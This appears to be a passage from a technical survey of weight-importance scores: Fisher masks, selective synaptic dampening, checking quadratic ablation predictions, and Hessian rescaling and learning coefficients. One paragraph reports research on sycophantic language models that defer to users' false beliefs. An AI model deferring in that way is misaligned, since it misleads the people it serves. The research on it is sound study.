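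They tested this on BERT-Large, a language model with 330 million weights, using GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) or how similar two sentences are (STS-B).

| Weights trained | Share of the model | GLUE average | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 82.5 | 61.0 | 86.5 |
| Highest Fisher scores | 0.5% | 82.6 | 61.6 | 86.5 |
| Random | 0.5% | 76.8 | 43.2 | 87.7 |
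| Highest Fisher scores | 0.08% | 81.3 | 56.4 | 85.7 |
| Biases only | 0.08% | 81.2 | 60.3 | 85.0 |

Training about 1.65 million weights chosen by Fisher score worked as well as training all 330 million. Computing the scores from 32 examples was enough to reach the best performance, and it made no difference whether the labels came from the model or the dataset. But choosing weights without regard to the task worked nearly as well. Training only the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, gave 81.2, against 81.3 for the same number of weights chosen by Fisher score.

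The random mask's low average may also be partly due to the learning rates (which set the size of each training step) that Sung and colleagues tried, which went up to only 0.0001. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) found that sparse random masks need much larger rates, as high as 0.1 when training only 0.001% of the weights. With suitable rates, random masks did about as well as standard methods of fine-tuning with few trainable weights. On OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, training a random 0.001% of the weights performed within 2% of training a random 0.1%.

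Adam moves every weight by roughly the same amount, so the loss at first falls by about the learning rate multiplied by the sum of the slopes' absolute values. If random weights have slopes a tenth as steep as those in a FISH mask, they need ten times the learning rate to reduce the loss as quickly. A Fisher mask may therefore select weights that learn quickly at an ordinary learning rate, while many other weights could learn the task with larger steps.

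Li and colleagues' 2025 test doesn't settle this, because they fine-tuned BERT-Large before resetting the unchosen weights to their original values. Choosing weights by Fisher score worked much better than choosing them at random, but the randomly chosen weights were never trained to compensate for the reset ones, as they could have been if they were the only weights trained.

Fisher scores had a clearer advantage when Sung and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10. They trained 0.5% of the weights at a time and chose again after every pass through the data. Accuracy was 90.5% when they chose weights by Fisher score and 74.8% when they chose at random, compared with 93.9% when they trained all the weights. Keeping the first Fisher mask throughout reduced accuracy to 78.5%. Part of that drop comes from changing fewer weights in total, but the scores also describe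 the network at its current weights, which change greatly during training.

### Damping the weights that forgotten data use

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as one person's photographs, without retraining the network from scratch. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) introduced, computes two Fisher scores for each weight. F_f comes from the data to be forgotten and F_D from the whole training set. If F_f > α F_D, the weight shrinks:

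θ_new = β θ, where β = min(λ F_D / F_f, 1)

All other weights stay the same. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with scores of 50 and 2 shrinks to 4% of its size, while one with scores of 100 and 50 doesn't change, although it matters more for the unwanted data. The rule selects weights that specialise in the unwanted data, so it would also shrink a weight with scores of 0.005 and 0.0001, which hardly affects anything.

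If the data to be forgotten make up a fraction p of the training set, this ratio can't exceed 1/p, because F_D is computed over the whole training set, including those data, and so is at least p × F_f. With α = 10, SSD can't change any weight when the data to be forgotten are a tenth or more of the training set.

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on image classifiers. The table gives percentages for ResNet-18 before and after damping. The figures in brackets are for a network retrained without the unwanted images. The last column is the success rate of an attack that tries to recognise the unwanted images as training data.

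| Data to forget | Accuracy on other data | Accuracy on forgotten data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets, a class of their own | 76.3 → 74.5 (72.8) | 80.9 → 0 (0) | 93.4 → 2.2 (1.0) |
| Rockets, part of a vehicle class | 82.5 → 82.4 (81.5) | 79.3 → 2.2 (10.7) | 89.4 → 10.8 (3.9) |
| Sea, part of a larger class | 82.4 → 81.7 (81.3) | 96.3 → 75.4 (91.5) | 90.8 → 21.8 (52.1) |
| 100 random images | 90.7 → 88.7 (91.5) | 95.3 → 93.6 (94.1) | 75.8 → 72.7 (74.2) |

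The first row is weaker evidence than the second, because deleting the output neuron for "rocket" would also reduce accuracy on rockets to zero. In the second row, rockets share an output with other vehicles, and SSD still removed nearly all recognition of rockets while lowering accuracy elsewhere by only 0.1 points. For the sea images, it removed much more than retraining did. The last row shows little about forgetting, since the original network was already close to the retrained one. It does show a risk, because the average loss of two points had a standard deviation of 3.4 across runs.

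SSD changed only 1.7% of the network's weights to make it forget rockets as a separate class. An earlier method, Fisher forgetting, uses similar scores to add noise to every weight, and it reduced accuracy on the other 99 classes to 1.2%, so selecting weights was essential. Foster and colleagues compared SSD with other unlearning methods, but they did not test damping the same number of weights chosen by size or at random. Random damping would be unlikely to make the network forget only rockets, but a control would show to what extent SSD's loss of accuracy on the other classes was small simply because it changed so few weights.

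They also chose α and λ partly by experimenting on rockets, so the rocket results may look better than they should. They warn that repeated requests to forget will eventually harm the rest of the network.

A successor, loss-free SSD, divides each weight's ratio by the largest ratio in its layer. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) explains that this stops layers with large gradients from dominating the selection. But it also gives the highest-ranked weight in every layer a score of 1, even in a layer where no weight is very specialised.

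### Unlearning when the right weights are known

Foster and colleagues' results come from image classifiers. For language models, *SIMU* (2025) notes that most work on unlearning in selected weights used models like BERT, which fill in missing words, and that it is largely unexplored whether this work transfers to models that generate text. Such methods are also hard to judge because researchers usually don't know which weights store a fact.

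Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by choosing in advance which weights would learn about which people. They continued training OLMo models with one and seven billion weights on text about invented people, including their email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any of them. They chose three groups for the models to forget and three to keep.

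Leading unlearning methods suppressed the unwanted answers but were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the information. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple gradient-based method to the correct weights, it erased the information well and resisted those attacks.

Researchers could use these models to test SSD's ratio directly. They would rank the eligible weights by F_f / F_D and count how many of the top ones belong to the three groups to be forgotten. Weights chosen at random would belong to those groups 15% of the time. A high count would be encouraging but not conclusive, because ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to a preselected 5% of the weights.

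### Choosing useful weights without finding the mechanism

Success at merging, training or erasing shows that a score is useful for choosing weights, but not that the chosen weights carry out the computation. BERT learned new tasks almost equally well whether training changed only its biases or an equal number of high-Fisher weights, so good performance after training a set of weights doesn't show that the task depends on that set in particular. Boglioni and colleagues also cite earlier work in which editing and unlearning could succeed without changing the weights that localisation methods had picked out.

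Erasing is a stronger test because it removes something the network already had, but it can still mislead. Suppose a network stores a fact in one weight, w = 3, and reads it out with another, v = 1, so that its output is vwx. With x = 1 and squared error, the Fisher score is w² = 9 for v and v² = 1 for w, so the weight that only reads out the fact scores higher. Setting v to zero makes the output zero, but w is still 3, and a new connection could read it.

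*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) raises the same concern about choosing parts of a language model by their effect on its output, and instead edits the layers that look up facts. To find these layers for sports facts, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the correct sport from the activations at different layers.

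## Checking the quadratic prediction against a real ablation

Predictions from derivatives at the trained weights are reliable only for small weight changes, and an ablation is rarely small. Deleting an attention head, for example, sets all its weights to zero. In a model with activations 4,096 numbers wide and heads of width 128, one head's output matrix alone has 524,288 weights. At a minimum of the loss, doubling a short step in the weights quadruples the predicted rise in loss but multiplies the prediction's error by about eight.

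The obvious way to check the prediction is to delete the part and measure the loss. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) that pruning papers almost never reported how much the loss changed immediately after pruning, so readers couldn't tell whether pruning with a better model of the loss preserved the loss better.

### Where the error comes from

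Most saliency formulas assume that the gradient is zero. For a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.1, optimal brain damage (OBD) predicts that setting the weight to zero raises the loss by 0.0125. If the loss also has a slope of 0.02 along this weight, the slope term subtracts 0.01, so the net rise is 0.0025. With a slope of −0.02, the rise is 0.0225. Two weights with the same OBD score can therefore differ ninefold in how much their deletion raises the loss.

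Even if the gradient starts at zero, deleting weights can make it nonzero. If the curvature along a direction is 4 and earlier deletions have moved the weights by 0.1 along it, the slope is now 0.4. Moving another 0.1 in the same direction raises the loss by 0.06, but the curvature term alone gives 0.02.

Scores for separate parts also leave out interactions. For example, OBD's scores for two weights added up to 2, but deleting both raised the loss by 3.9. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) measured how much a diagonal score ignores in a small image classifier. He took random blocks of 32 neurons from a layer of 256 and computed the second derivatives of the loss with respect to their activations. On average, the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the off-diagonal part was 0.849 times that of the full matrix, which corresponds to about 72% of the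 sum of squared entries.

Saturated outputs cause a different error. Suppose a network answers "yes" with a logit of 6, which is a probability of 0.9975, and the whole logit comes from the component we want to delete. The curvature of the KL divergence is p(1 − p) = 0.00247, so the quadratic estimate for moving the logit to 0 is

½ × 0.00247 × 6² = 0.044

After the deletion the probability is 0.5, and the true divergence is

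0.9975 log(0.9975/0.5) + 0.0025 log(0.0025/0.5) = 0.676

The estimate is too low by a factor of about fifteen. The table shows how the gap opens as we shrink the component gradually.

| Fraction removed | Logit | Quadratic estimate | True divergence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 0.0028 | 0.0049 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.011 | 0.039 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.025 | 0.188 | 7.5 |
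| 1 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.676 | 15 |

The curvature at a logit of 0 is 0.25, about a hundred times the curvature at 6, but a measurement at the original weights doesn't detect this difference. Removing a component that supports many confident answers can therefore look nearly harmless. If the network starts out undecided, the estimate is too high instead. Moving a logit from 0 to 6 gives an estimate of 4.5, while the true divergence is 2.3.

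The quadratic prediction can be wrong when deleting a weight switches a ReLU neuron on or off, because it uses derivatives computed before the switch. Suppose a neuron receives 2 from the weight we delete and −1 from everything else, so it outputs 1. After the deletion it receives −1 and outputs 0, so its output falls by 1. If the neuron had stayed on, as the prediction assumes, its output would have fallen by 2. If the loss is half the squared change in output, the predicted rise is 2 and the actual rise is 0.5. The prediction can also be too low when the neuron starts off. If it receives −4 from the weight and 3 from everything else, its derivatives are zero and the predicted rise is 0, but deleting the weight makes it output 3 and raises the loss by 4.5.

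Finally, later layers can compensate for a deleted component. Suppose one component adds a = 3 to the output and a backup in a later layer adds max(0, 2 − a), which is zero while the first component is present. Deleting the first component switches the backup on, so the output falls by 1 instead of 3. The predicted rise in loss is 4.5, and the actual rise is 0.5. Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, can have a similar effect by enlarging whatever is left. In these cases the ablation measures the change in loss correctly, but a small change doesn't mean that the component contributed little to the original output.

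### Switching off every neuron in turn

In a small network, researchers can compare derivative-based scores with the measured effect of every deletion. Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017) did this for neurons instead of weights in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*. They switched off one neuron at a time, measured the error, and compared the resulting ranking with those from first-order and second-order estimates. Their digit-recognition networks had 100 sigmoid neurons in one or two layers.

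They first tried ranking the neurons once and removing them in that order. The error started to rise as soon as they removed neurons, whichever ranking they used. The brute-force ranking has no approximation error for single neurons, so its failure must come from interactions between neurons, which no score for an individual neuron can capture.

They then re-ranked the remaining neurons after every removal. Brute force could now remove almost 60% of the neurons in the one-layer network and up to 40% in the two-layer network with no major loss in performance. The second-order estimates were consistently better than the first-order ones, but both made mistakes that brute force avoided. On two toy tasks, in which the network classified points as inside or outside a shape, the second-order ranking came very close to brute force until the error began to climb.

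The failure is clearest in networks trained to compute the cosine function. In one with 20 neurons, the error rose sharply after the second-order method removed a few neurons, then returned to zero after it removed the sixth. Sharma and colleagues explain that the removed neurons had been cancelling one another, so removing only some of them caused an error that lasted until the rest were gone. In a network with 100 neurons, brute force removed about 90 before the error rose noticeably, while the second-order ranking removed more than 50.

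Sharma and colleagues also scaled individual neurons' outputs, from zero to several times their normal size, and plotted the error. They describe the curves as too complex for straight lines or parabolas. Sigmoid neurons don't switch on and off abruptly as ReLU neurons can, so saturation and interactions are more likely causes. The percentages may not carry over to large networks, because a task like the cosine function needs only about 11 neurons and the rest are not needed.

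### Better predictions, but not better networks

Laurent and colleagues tested larger networks and much heavier pruning. They removed 98.85% of the weights of a digit-recognition network and 95.6% of the weights of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, VGG11 and a version of ResNet-18. They compared four scores: the size of the weight, OBD, the gradient term alone, and the gradient and curvature terms together. The last of these is

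|−g w + ½ h w²|

where g is the slope for the weight and h its curvature. They pruned in up to 140 steps and recomputed the derivatives on 1,000 examples before each one, without retraining in between. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the error rate, using the best settings for each measurement.

| Network | Measured | Size | OBD | Gradient | Gradient and curvature |
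|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | After pruning | 72.1 | 64.9 | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| Digits | After fine-tuning | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| VGG11 | After pruning | 56.2 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| VGG11 | After fine-tuning | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-18 | After pruning | 74.1 | 49.1 | 26.8 | 21.5 |
| ResNet-18 | After fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Immediately after pruning, the scores that model the loss did far better than weight size. OBD did worse than the other two because it leaves out the gradient, which is no longer zero after the first step. Adding curvature to the gradient helped little, probably because each of the 140 steps was fairly small, and for small steps the gradient term outweighs the curvature term.

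Fine-tuning removed nearly all of these differences. Laurent and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the change in loss from pruning and the error after fine-tuning. This correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.67 for the digit network, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for ResNet-18. One pass through the training data erased the advantage in loss on the two CIFAR-10 networks. Choosing weights still required some care, because networks pruned at random to the same level could not be retrained on CIFAR-10.

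These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to use better loss models to make networks smaller. They matter less for learning what the original network relies on, because the relevant measurement is then the one taken right after the deletion, where the better loss models clearly helped.

### How far the approximation reaches

The quadratic approximation can hold over quite a large change. Singh and Alistarh pruned three layers of a trained ResNet-20 to 50% sparsity, one layer at a time, and plotted both the actual training loss and the loss predicted from the inverse empirical Fisher as pruning progressed. The two curves stayed close for all three layers. The agreement is somewhat less impressive because researchers can freely choose the amount of damping, which shifts the predicted curve up or down.

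In *Efficient Joint Optimization of Layer-Adaptive Weight Pruning in Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimate how far pruning moves an image classifier's outputs. They treat the outputs as linear in the weights and add up the effects of the separate layers. When the behavioural loss is the squared difference in outputs, treating the outputs as linear gives the quadratic approximation of that loss. Their estimates were close to the measured distances overall, but the error grew when they removed more than about 50% of the weights, so the limit again seems to be about half. They also pruned pairs of neighbouring layers in ResNet-32 and found that the joint effect was nearly the sum of the two separate effects. This is encouraging for neighbouring layers, but it doesn't test interactions within a layer.

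In continual learning, the corresponding question is how far a network can move for a new task before the quadratic model of the old tasks fails. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, show what the model predicts. If training on earlier tasks has caused no forgetting so far, learning task t raises the average loss on the old tasks by

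½ Δᵀ [(1/t) Σ H_o] Δ

where Δ is the latest change to the weights and the sum covers the Hessians of the earlier tasks, each taken at the weights the network had after learning that task. If there has already been some forgetting, the formula gains a term proportional to Δ, which is the slope that earlier movements have created.

Several methods protect old tasks by keeping Δ in directions where this expression is zero. Their guarantee assumes that training on each task ends near a minimum and that the weights for different tasks lie close together. Lanzillotta and colleagues consider the second assumption much easier to violate. They note that researchers often check neither, so they devote a large part of their own experiments to the second. The safe distance need not be the same in every direction. In the saturation example, the estimate stays within a factor of two until the logit has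 fallen by about 1.8, and a component that feeds the logit through larger weights will reach that limit sooner.

Asiaee gives a bound on the error for one kind of ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with a constant c. Let δ be the difference between c and the activation on a given input, and let ρ be the largest third derivative of the loss along the way. His proof shows that the quadratic prediction is wrong by at most

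(ρ/6) × average of |δ|³

Replacing a neuron's activation with its average gives a smaller bound than replacing it with zero. If the neuron outputs 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the others, setting it to 5 gives an average |δ|³ of 1, and setting it to 0 gives 140.

The bound is a weak guarantee in practice, however. For the logit of 6, ρ is about 0.096, so the bound allows an error of 3.46, while the estimate was 0.044 and the actual error was 0.63. For ReLU networks, Asiaee's bound on ρ includes a factor found by multiplying together the most that each later weight matrix can stretch a vector, then cubing the product. If five later layers can each double a vector's length, this factor is 32³ = 32,768. The formula also holds only if no ReLU neuron switches on or off during the change, and a full ablation is likely to switch some.

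### Tests in transformers

In the same paper, Asiaee pruned DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer whose accuracy was 84.6%. He replaced between a quarter and three quarters of the hidden neurons in the last block's MLP, each with a constant. Before any fine-tuning, accuracy stayed between 83.2% and 84.6% when he chose the neurons at random or by any of three simpler scores. It fell to between 71.6% and 76.1% when he chose them by a second-order score and also used gradients and curvature to set the constants.

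Interactions probably explain why the more elaborate method did worse than chance. In his small image classifier, Asiaee traced a similar failure to fitting each constant separately. Suppose an output is 1 too low and any one of ten neurons could correct it with a different constant. If the constants are fitted separately, all ten neurons make the correction and the output ends up 9 too high. The loss, defined as half the squared error, rises from 0.5 to 40.5. Refitting the constants together repaired the worst of the damage. The transformer result comes from one run per setting, with scores that used the block's output as a stand-in for the logits, so it is better treated as a warning than as a measurement of how second-order scores perform in general.

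First-order scores have done better at picking out weights in language models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) looked for weights that make a model defer to a user's false beliefs. They estimated the effect of deleting each weight as −w times its slope, averaged over 512 deferential answers, and used a second score to protect weights that ordinary answers depend on. They then set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

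Both models deferred less often, including on new questions and with new wordings, and performed about as well as before on general tasks. The ablation also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, although none of the examples used to score the weights contained such corrections. Shapira and colleagues used the estimates only to choose weights, so their results support the selection but don't show whether the predicted effect sizes were right.

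Deleting the individual weights that can ruin a language model would be a demanding test of whether the quadratic prediction gets the size of the loss increase right. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, the jump in perplexity corresponded to a rise of about 8.4 in the average loss per token. The quadratic prediction for the same deletion would take one gradient and one Hessian-vector product at the original weights. If the predicted increase were only 0.1, ranking by curvature could easily place these two weights among many harmless ones.

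### A working check

Once researchers have the predictions from a curvature score, they can test the score on their own model using only forward passes. They should use examples that were not used to compute the score.

1. Choose perhaps 200 components: some with high scores, some with low scores, and some at random with matching layers and sizes.
2. Multiply each component by 1 − t, with t rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and record the loss each time. Plot it against the prediction, t gᵀδ + ½ t² δᵀHδ, where δ is the full deletion.
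3. At t = 1, compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes. Look separately at the components with low scores, because a good overall correlation can hide a few disastrous mistakes among them.
4. Delete components in pairs. Subtract the two separate changes in loss from the joint change, and compare what is left with the quadratic prediction for the interaction, δ₁ᵀHδ₂.

The sweep takes 2,000 runs through the test examples, plus one for the original model. The 200 components form 19,900 possible pairs, so it makes sense to test a sample that includes pairs from the same layer, neighbouring layers and distant layers.

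The shape of the plot helps to identify the cause, though several causes can act together.

| What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The curves differ from the start, in proportion to t | The prediction leaves out the gradient |
| The curves differ from the start, in proportion to t² | The curvature matrix is wrong, or ignores interactions inside the component |
| The curves agree at first, then the actual loss climbs away | Saturated outputs |
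| The actual loss bends abruptly | Neurons switching on or off |
| The actual loss levels off or falls back | Later layers are compensating |
| Single deletions agree but pairs don't | Interactions between components |

Low correlation is a different failure from estimates of the wrong size. If the quadratic estimate were fifteen times too low for every component, the ranking would still be perfect, so the estimate would be good enough for choosing what to delete but useless for deciding how much can be removed before the model breaks.

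### What the remedies cost

The logit of 6 shows how much the main remedies can recover.

| Method | Estimated divergence |
|---|---|
| One step, curvature only | 0.044 |
| Four equal steps, curvature only | 0.23 |
| Four equal steps, gradient and curvature | 0.58 |
| Curvature averaged along the path, from four points | 0.62 |
| Actual ablation | 0.676 |

Adding the gradient is the easiest improvement, because researchers have usually computed it already. With a behavioural loss, however, a Fisher matrix recomputed after the first step measures distance from the partly ablated network, not from the original, which is why the second row of the table falls so far short. To get the missing gradient, researchers must store the original network's outputs and compare the partly ablated network's outputs with them at every step.

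Each step needs new derivatives, so Laurent and colleagues' 140 small steps took about 140 times as much scoring as a single step. They found that removing a fixed share of the remaining weights at each step preserved the loss as well as removing a fixed number, in roughly a tenth as many steps. In Asiaee's image classifier, recomputing the scores while replacing half the neurons raised agreement with the original network from 58.4% to 61.4% on a test that swaps internal activations between inputs. Re-ranking neurons by testing every remaining one before each removal is practical only in small networks. Removing 100 neurons this way takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 runs.

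Laurent and colleagues also added a penalty of ½λw² to each score, which makes the method less likely to delete large weights. The penalty takes almost no computation, but researchers have to tune λ, and a very large λ makes the score rank weights by size. The penalty reduced the damage especially on CIFAR-10, where even pruning in 140 steps meant deleting tens of thousands of weights at a time.

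Averaging the curvature along the path rests on an exact formula for a smooth loss:

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) = gᵀδ + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(θ + tδ)δ dt

The quadratic approximation replaces H(θ + tδ) with H(θ). Measuring the Hessian at several points along the path from θ to θ + δ corrects for saturation, and it detects neurons that switch on or off if the points fall on both sides of the switch. Each point requires another Hessian-vector product. Away from θ, the Fisher matrix can't fully substitute for the Hessian, because the remainder term returns once the outputs differ from the original ones.

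For a single component, the quadratic prediction isn't worth computing, since an actual ablation takes one forward pass per example and has no approximation error. Derivatives are useful when there are too many candidates to ablate, because one backward pass gives a slope for every weight. A sensible approach is to shortlist components by score, ablate everything on the shortlist, and also ablate a random sample of the low-scoring components. If all 300 components in a random sample prove harmless to ablate, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the other low-scoring components are harmful to ablate. In a model with seven billion weights, however, 1% is still 70 million, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss a single critical weight.

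## Directions that second derivatives misjudge

Even an exact Hessian can give a misleading picture of which directions matter, for two reasons. First, its eigenvalues and eigenvectors depend on how the network divides scale between its layers, and that division can change without changing what the network computes. Second, a zero eigenvalue rules out only a quadratic rise in the loss, so the loss may still rise as the fourth power of the step.

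### One function at two scales

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, with zero loss. Wherever ab = 1, the Hessian is

```
H = | b²  1  |
    | 1   a² |
```

Its eigenvalues are a² + b², along the direction (b, a), and zero, along (a, −b).

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
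|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Steep direction | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.01, 1.00) |
| Flat direction | (0.71, −0.71) | (1.00, −0.01) |
| OBD saliency of each weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removing the steep direction, predicted and actual loss | 2 and 0.5 | 2 and 2 |
| Removing the flat direction, predicted and actual loss | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |

At (10, 0.1), the steep direction lies almost entirely along b and the flat direction almost entirely along a. Removing the flat direction therefore brings both a and the output close to zero, although the Hessian predicts no change. At (1, 1), the weights have no component along the flat direction, so removing it changes nothing.

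The OBD saliencies don't change, because multiplying a weight w by 10 divides its second derivative h by 100 and leaves h w² the same. The saliencies are also exact here, since deleting either weight makes the output zero and the loss ½.

If we multiply one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and divide the next by 10, the curvatures λμ of the K-FAC components in the two layers change by a factor of 100 in opposite directions, but the estimated increase in loss from removing a component, ½λμC², stays the same. Comparing λμ between layers is therefore unreliable. Merullo and colleagues compared components only within each weight matrix, where rescaling a whole layer changes every λμ by the same factor. Rescaling individual neurons could still have changed the ranking within a matrix.

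### How far rescaling can go

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) challenged a popular explanation that trained networks do well on new data because training finds flat minima. They used the fact that multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's output unchanged. This rescaling divides second derivatives within the first layer by α², multiplies those within the second by α², and does not change those linking the two.

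Rescaling can therefore turn any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into an equivalent one where the Hessian's top eigenvalue is as large as we like. In deeper networks, if the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, some rescaling makes at least r − n eigenvalues arbitrarily large at once. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume of low-loss weights is infinite around every minimum in which no layer is all zeros, so measuring that volume instead doesn't help.

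These proofs concern the weights a network could have, but training may never reach most of them. Weight decay, for example, penalizes (10, 0.1) more than (1, 1), because the squared weights add up to 100.01 instead of 2. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima ordinary training finds, the flatter ones tend to do better on new data. They object that flatness can't explain this unless we also specify how the weights express the function.

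*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes the gradient as well as the second derivatives, so the same argument would count against training by gradient descent.

Rescaling may also leave some of the information in the eigenvectors intact. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) rescaled a two-layer ReLU network and found that this changed the spectrum but not the link between the top eigenvectors and the boundary between predicted classes. The two-weight example suggests why, since its steep direction (b, a) is the gradient of the output at either scale. Moving along it therefore changes the output fastest, even though rescaling changes how much each weight moves.

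### Correcting for scale

Most proposed corrections produce one number for a whole network or layer. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) takes the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, and finds its lowest value under this kind of rescaling. If two layers contribute t₁ and t₂ to the trace, the minimum is 2√(t₁t₂). At (10, 0.1) the contributions are 0.01 and 100, so the minimum is 2, the same as at (1, 1). *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses only each eigenvalue's share of the total. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant doesn't change those shares, but rescaling its neurons by different amounts can.

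*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) answers Dinh and colleagues differently. It judges a minimum by its Bayesian evidence, which depends on each Hessian eigenvalue only through its ratio to the strength of the penalty on the weights. Rescaling the weights changes the eigenvalues, but the penalty must be rescaled to match if the model is to stay the same, so the ratios don't change.

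A more general approach treats all the weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point. In the example, that point is given by the product f = ab. The loss is ½(f − 1)², and its curvature in f is 1 at either scale. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses this approach in small networks to separate flatness caused by symmetry from flatness in the function itself. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) also treats networks that differ only in the order of their hidden neurons as the same point. But this approach requires knowing the symmetries, and *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers have richer symmetries than rescaling.

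We can't use any of these numbers to choose which directions to look at. A simple correction is to measure each weight's change as a fraction of its current size, which replaces the entry H_ij with w_i H_ij w_j. In the example, all four entries become 1 at both scales. The steep direction then raises both weights by the same percentage, and the flat direction raises one and lowers the other by the same percentage. The diagonal entries are twice the OBD saliencies, and the off-diagonal entries add the interactions that OBD leaves out. However, this matrix gives no curvature to a weight that is currently zero, and it doesn't correct for symmetries that mix weights, such as those between the paired matrices in an attention head.

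Rescaling can change the size of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues, but not how many there are. That number is still an unreliable measure of how many directions matter, because of the Hessian's second fault.

### Flat to second order only

Compare three losses of a single weight, each with a minimum at w = 0.

| | w² | w⁴ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian at zero | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of a step of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
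| Cost of a step of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Width of the region with loss below ε | 2ε^½ | 2ε^¼ | Unlimited |
| That width when ε = 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 | Unlimited |

The Hessian can't tell w⁴ from a constant, although a unit step costs as much for w⁴ as for w². The width of the low-loss region separates all three. With several weights, the width becomes a volume V(ε), and near a minimum it follows

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

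The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a central quantity in singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models in which different weights can give the same function. The coefficient is ½ for w², ¼ for w⁴ and zero for a constant. The whole number m is usually less important. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) define λ near a single minimum and interpret it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance ε halves. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the effective parameter count from earlier approaches 2λ.

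The effective number of parameters, 2λ, equals the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues if the loss is either quadratic or constant along every direction. Otherwise, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, that number is only a lower bound on 2λ. Suppose the loss is a sum of separate terms in ten weights: four weights contribute quadratically, three contribute as w⁴, and three have no effect. The Hessian at the minimum has four nonzero eigenvalues, but 2λ is 4 + 3 × ½ = 5.5.

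A more realistic example is an unused neuron with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b. Because the neuron should contribute nothing, the loss is ½(ab)². The Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue at (a, b) = (1, 0) but none at (0, 0), where weight decay tends to push unused weights. The learning coefficient is ½ at both points, which corresponds to one effective parameter. The zero-loss weights form a cross, which a quadratic approximation at its centre can't describe.

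Measuring the loss along a straight line can make a flat direction look quartic when the weights can in fact move without changing the loss. Doubling the step multiplies the loss by 16 along a quartic direction and by 4 along a quadratic one. In the earlier two-weight network, a step of length t from (1, 1) along the flat direction gives ab = 1 − t²/2 and a loss of t⁴/8, which matches the quartic pattern. The loss rises because the step follows a straight line while the zero-loss weights lie on a curve. Moving along that curve keeps the loss at zero, so the learning coefficient is ½, not the ¾ that a quartic direction would give.

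If K-FAC's activation matrix A has a zero eigenvalue, the weights can move any distance along the corresponding input direction without changing the network's outputs on the dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that a zero eigenvalue on the gradient side doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough change can, for instance, switch on a ReLU neuron that was off for every example.

### Estimating the learning coefficient by sampling

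Calculating λ exactly is intractable for most networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate it from random weight settings near the trained weights θ*. The probability of choosing θ is proportional to

exp(−nβ L(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ*‖²)

where n is the number of examples, β = 1/log n, and γ sets how strongly the samples are pulled back towards θ*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − L(θ*))

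For the loss w², without the pull toward the trained weights, the average sampled loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is exactly ½. For w⁴ the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives ¼. The average is lower for w⁴ because the loss is flatter near its minimum, so a wider range of weights has low loss.

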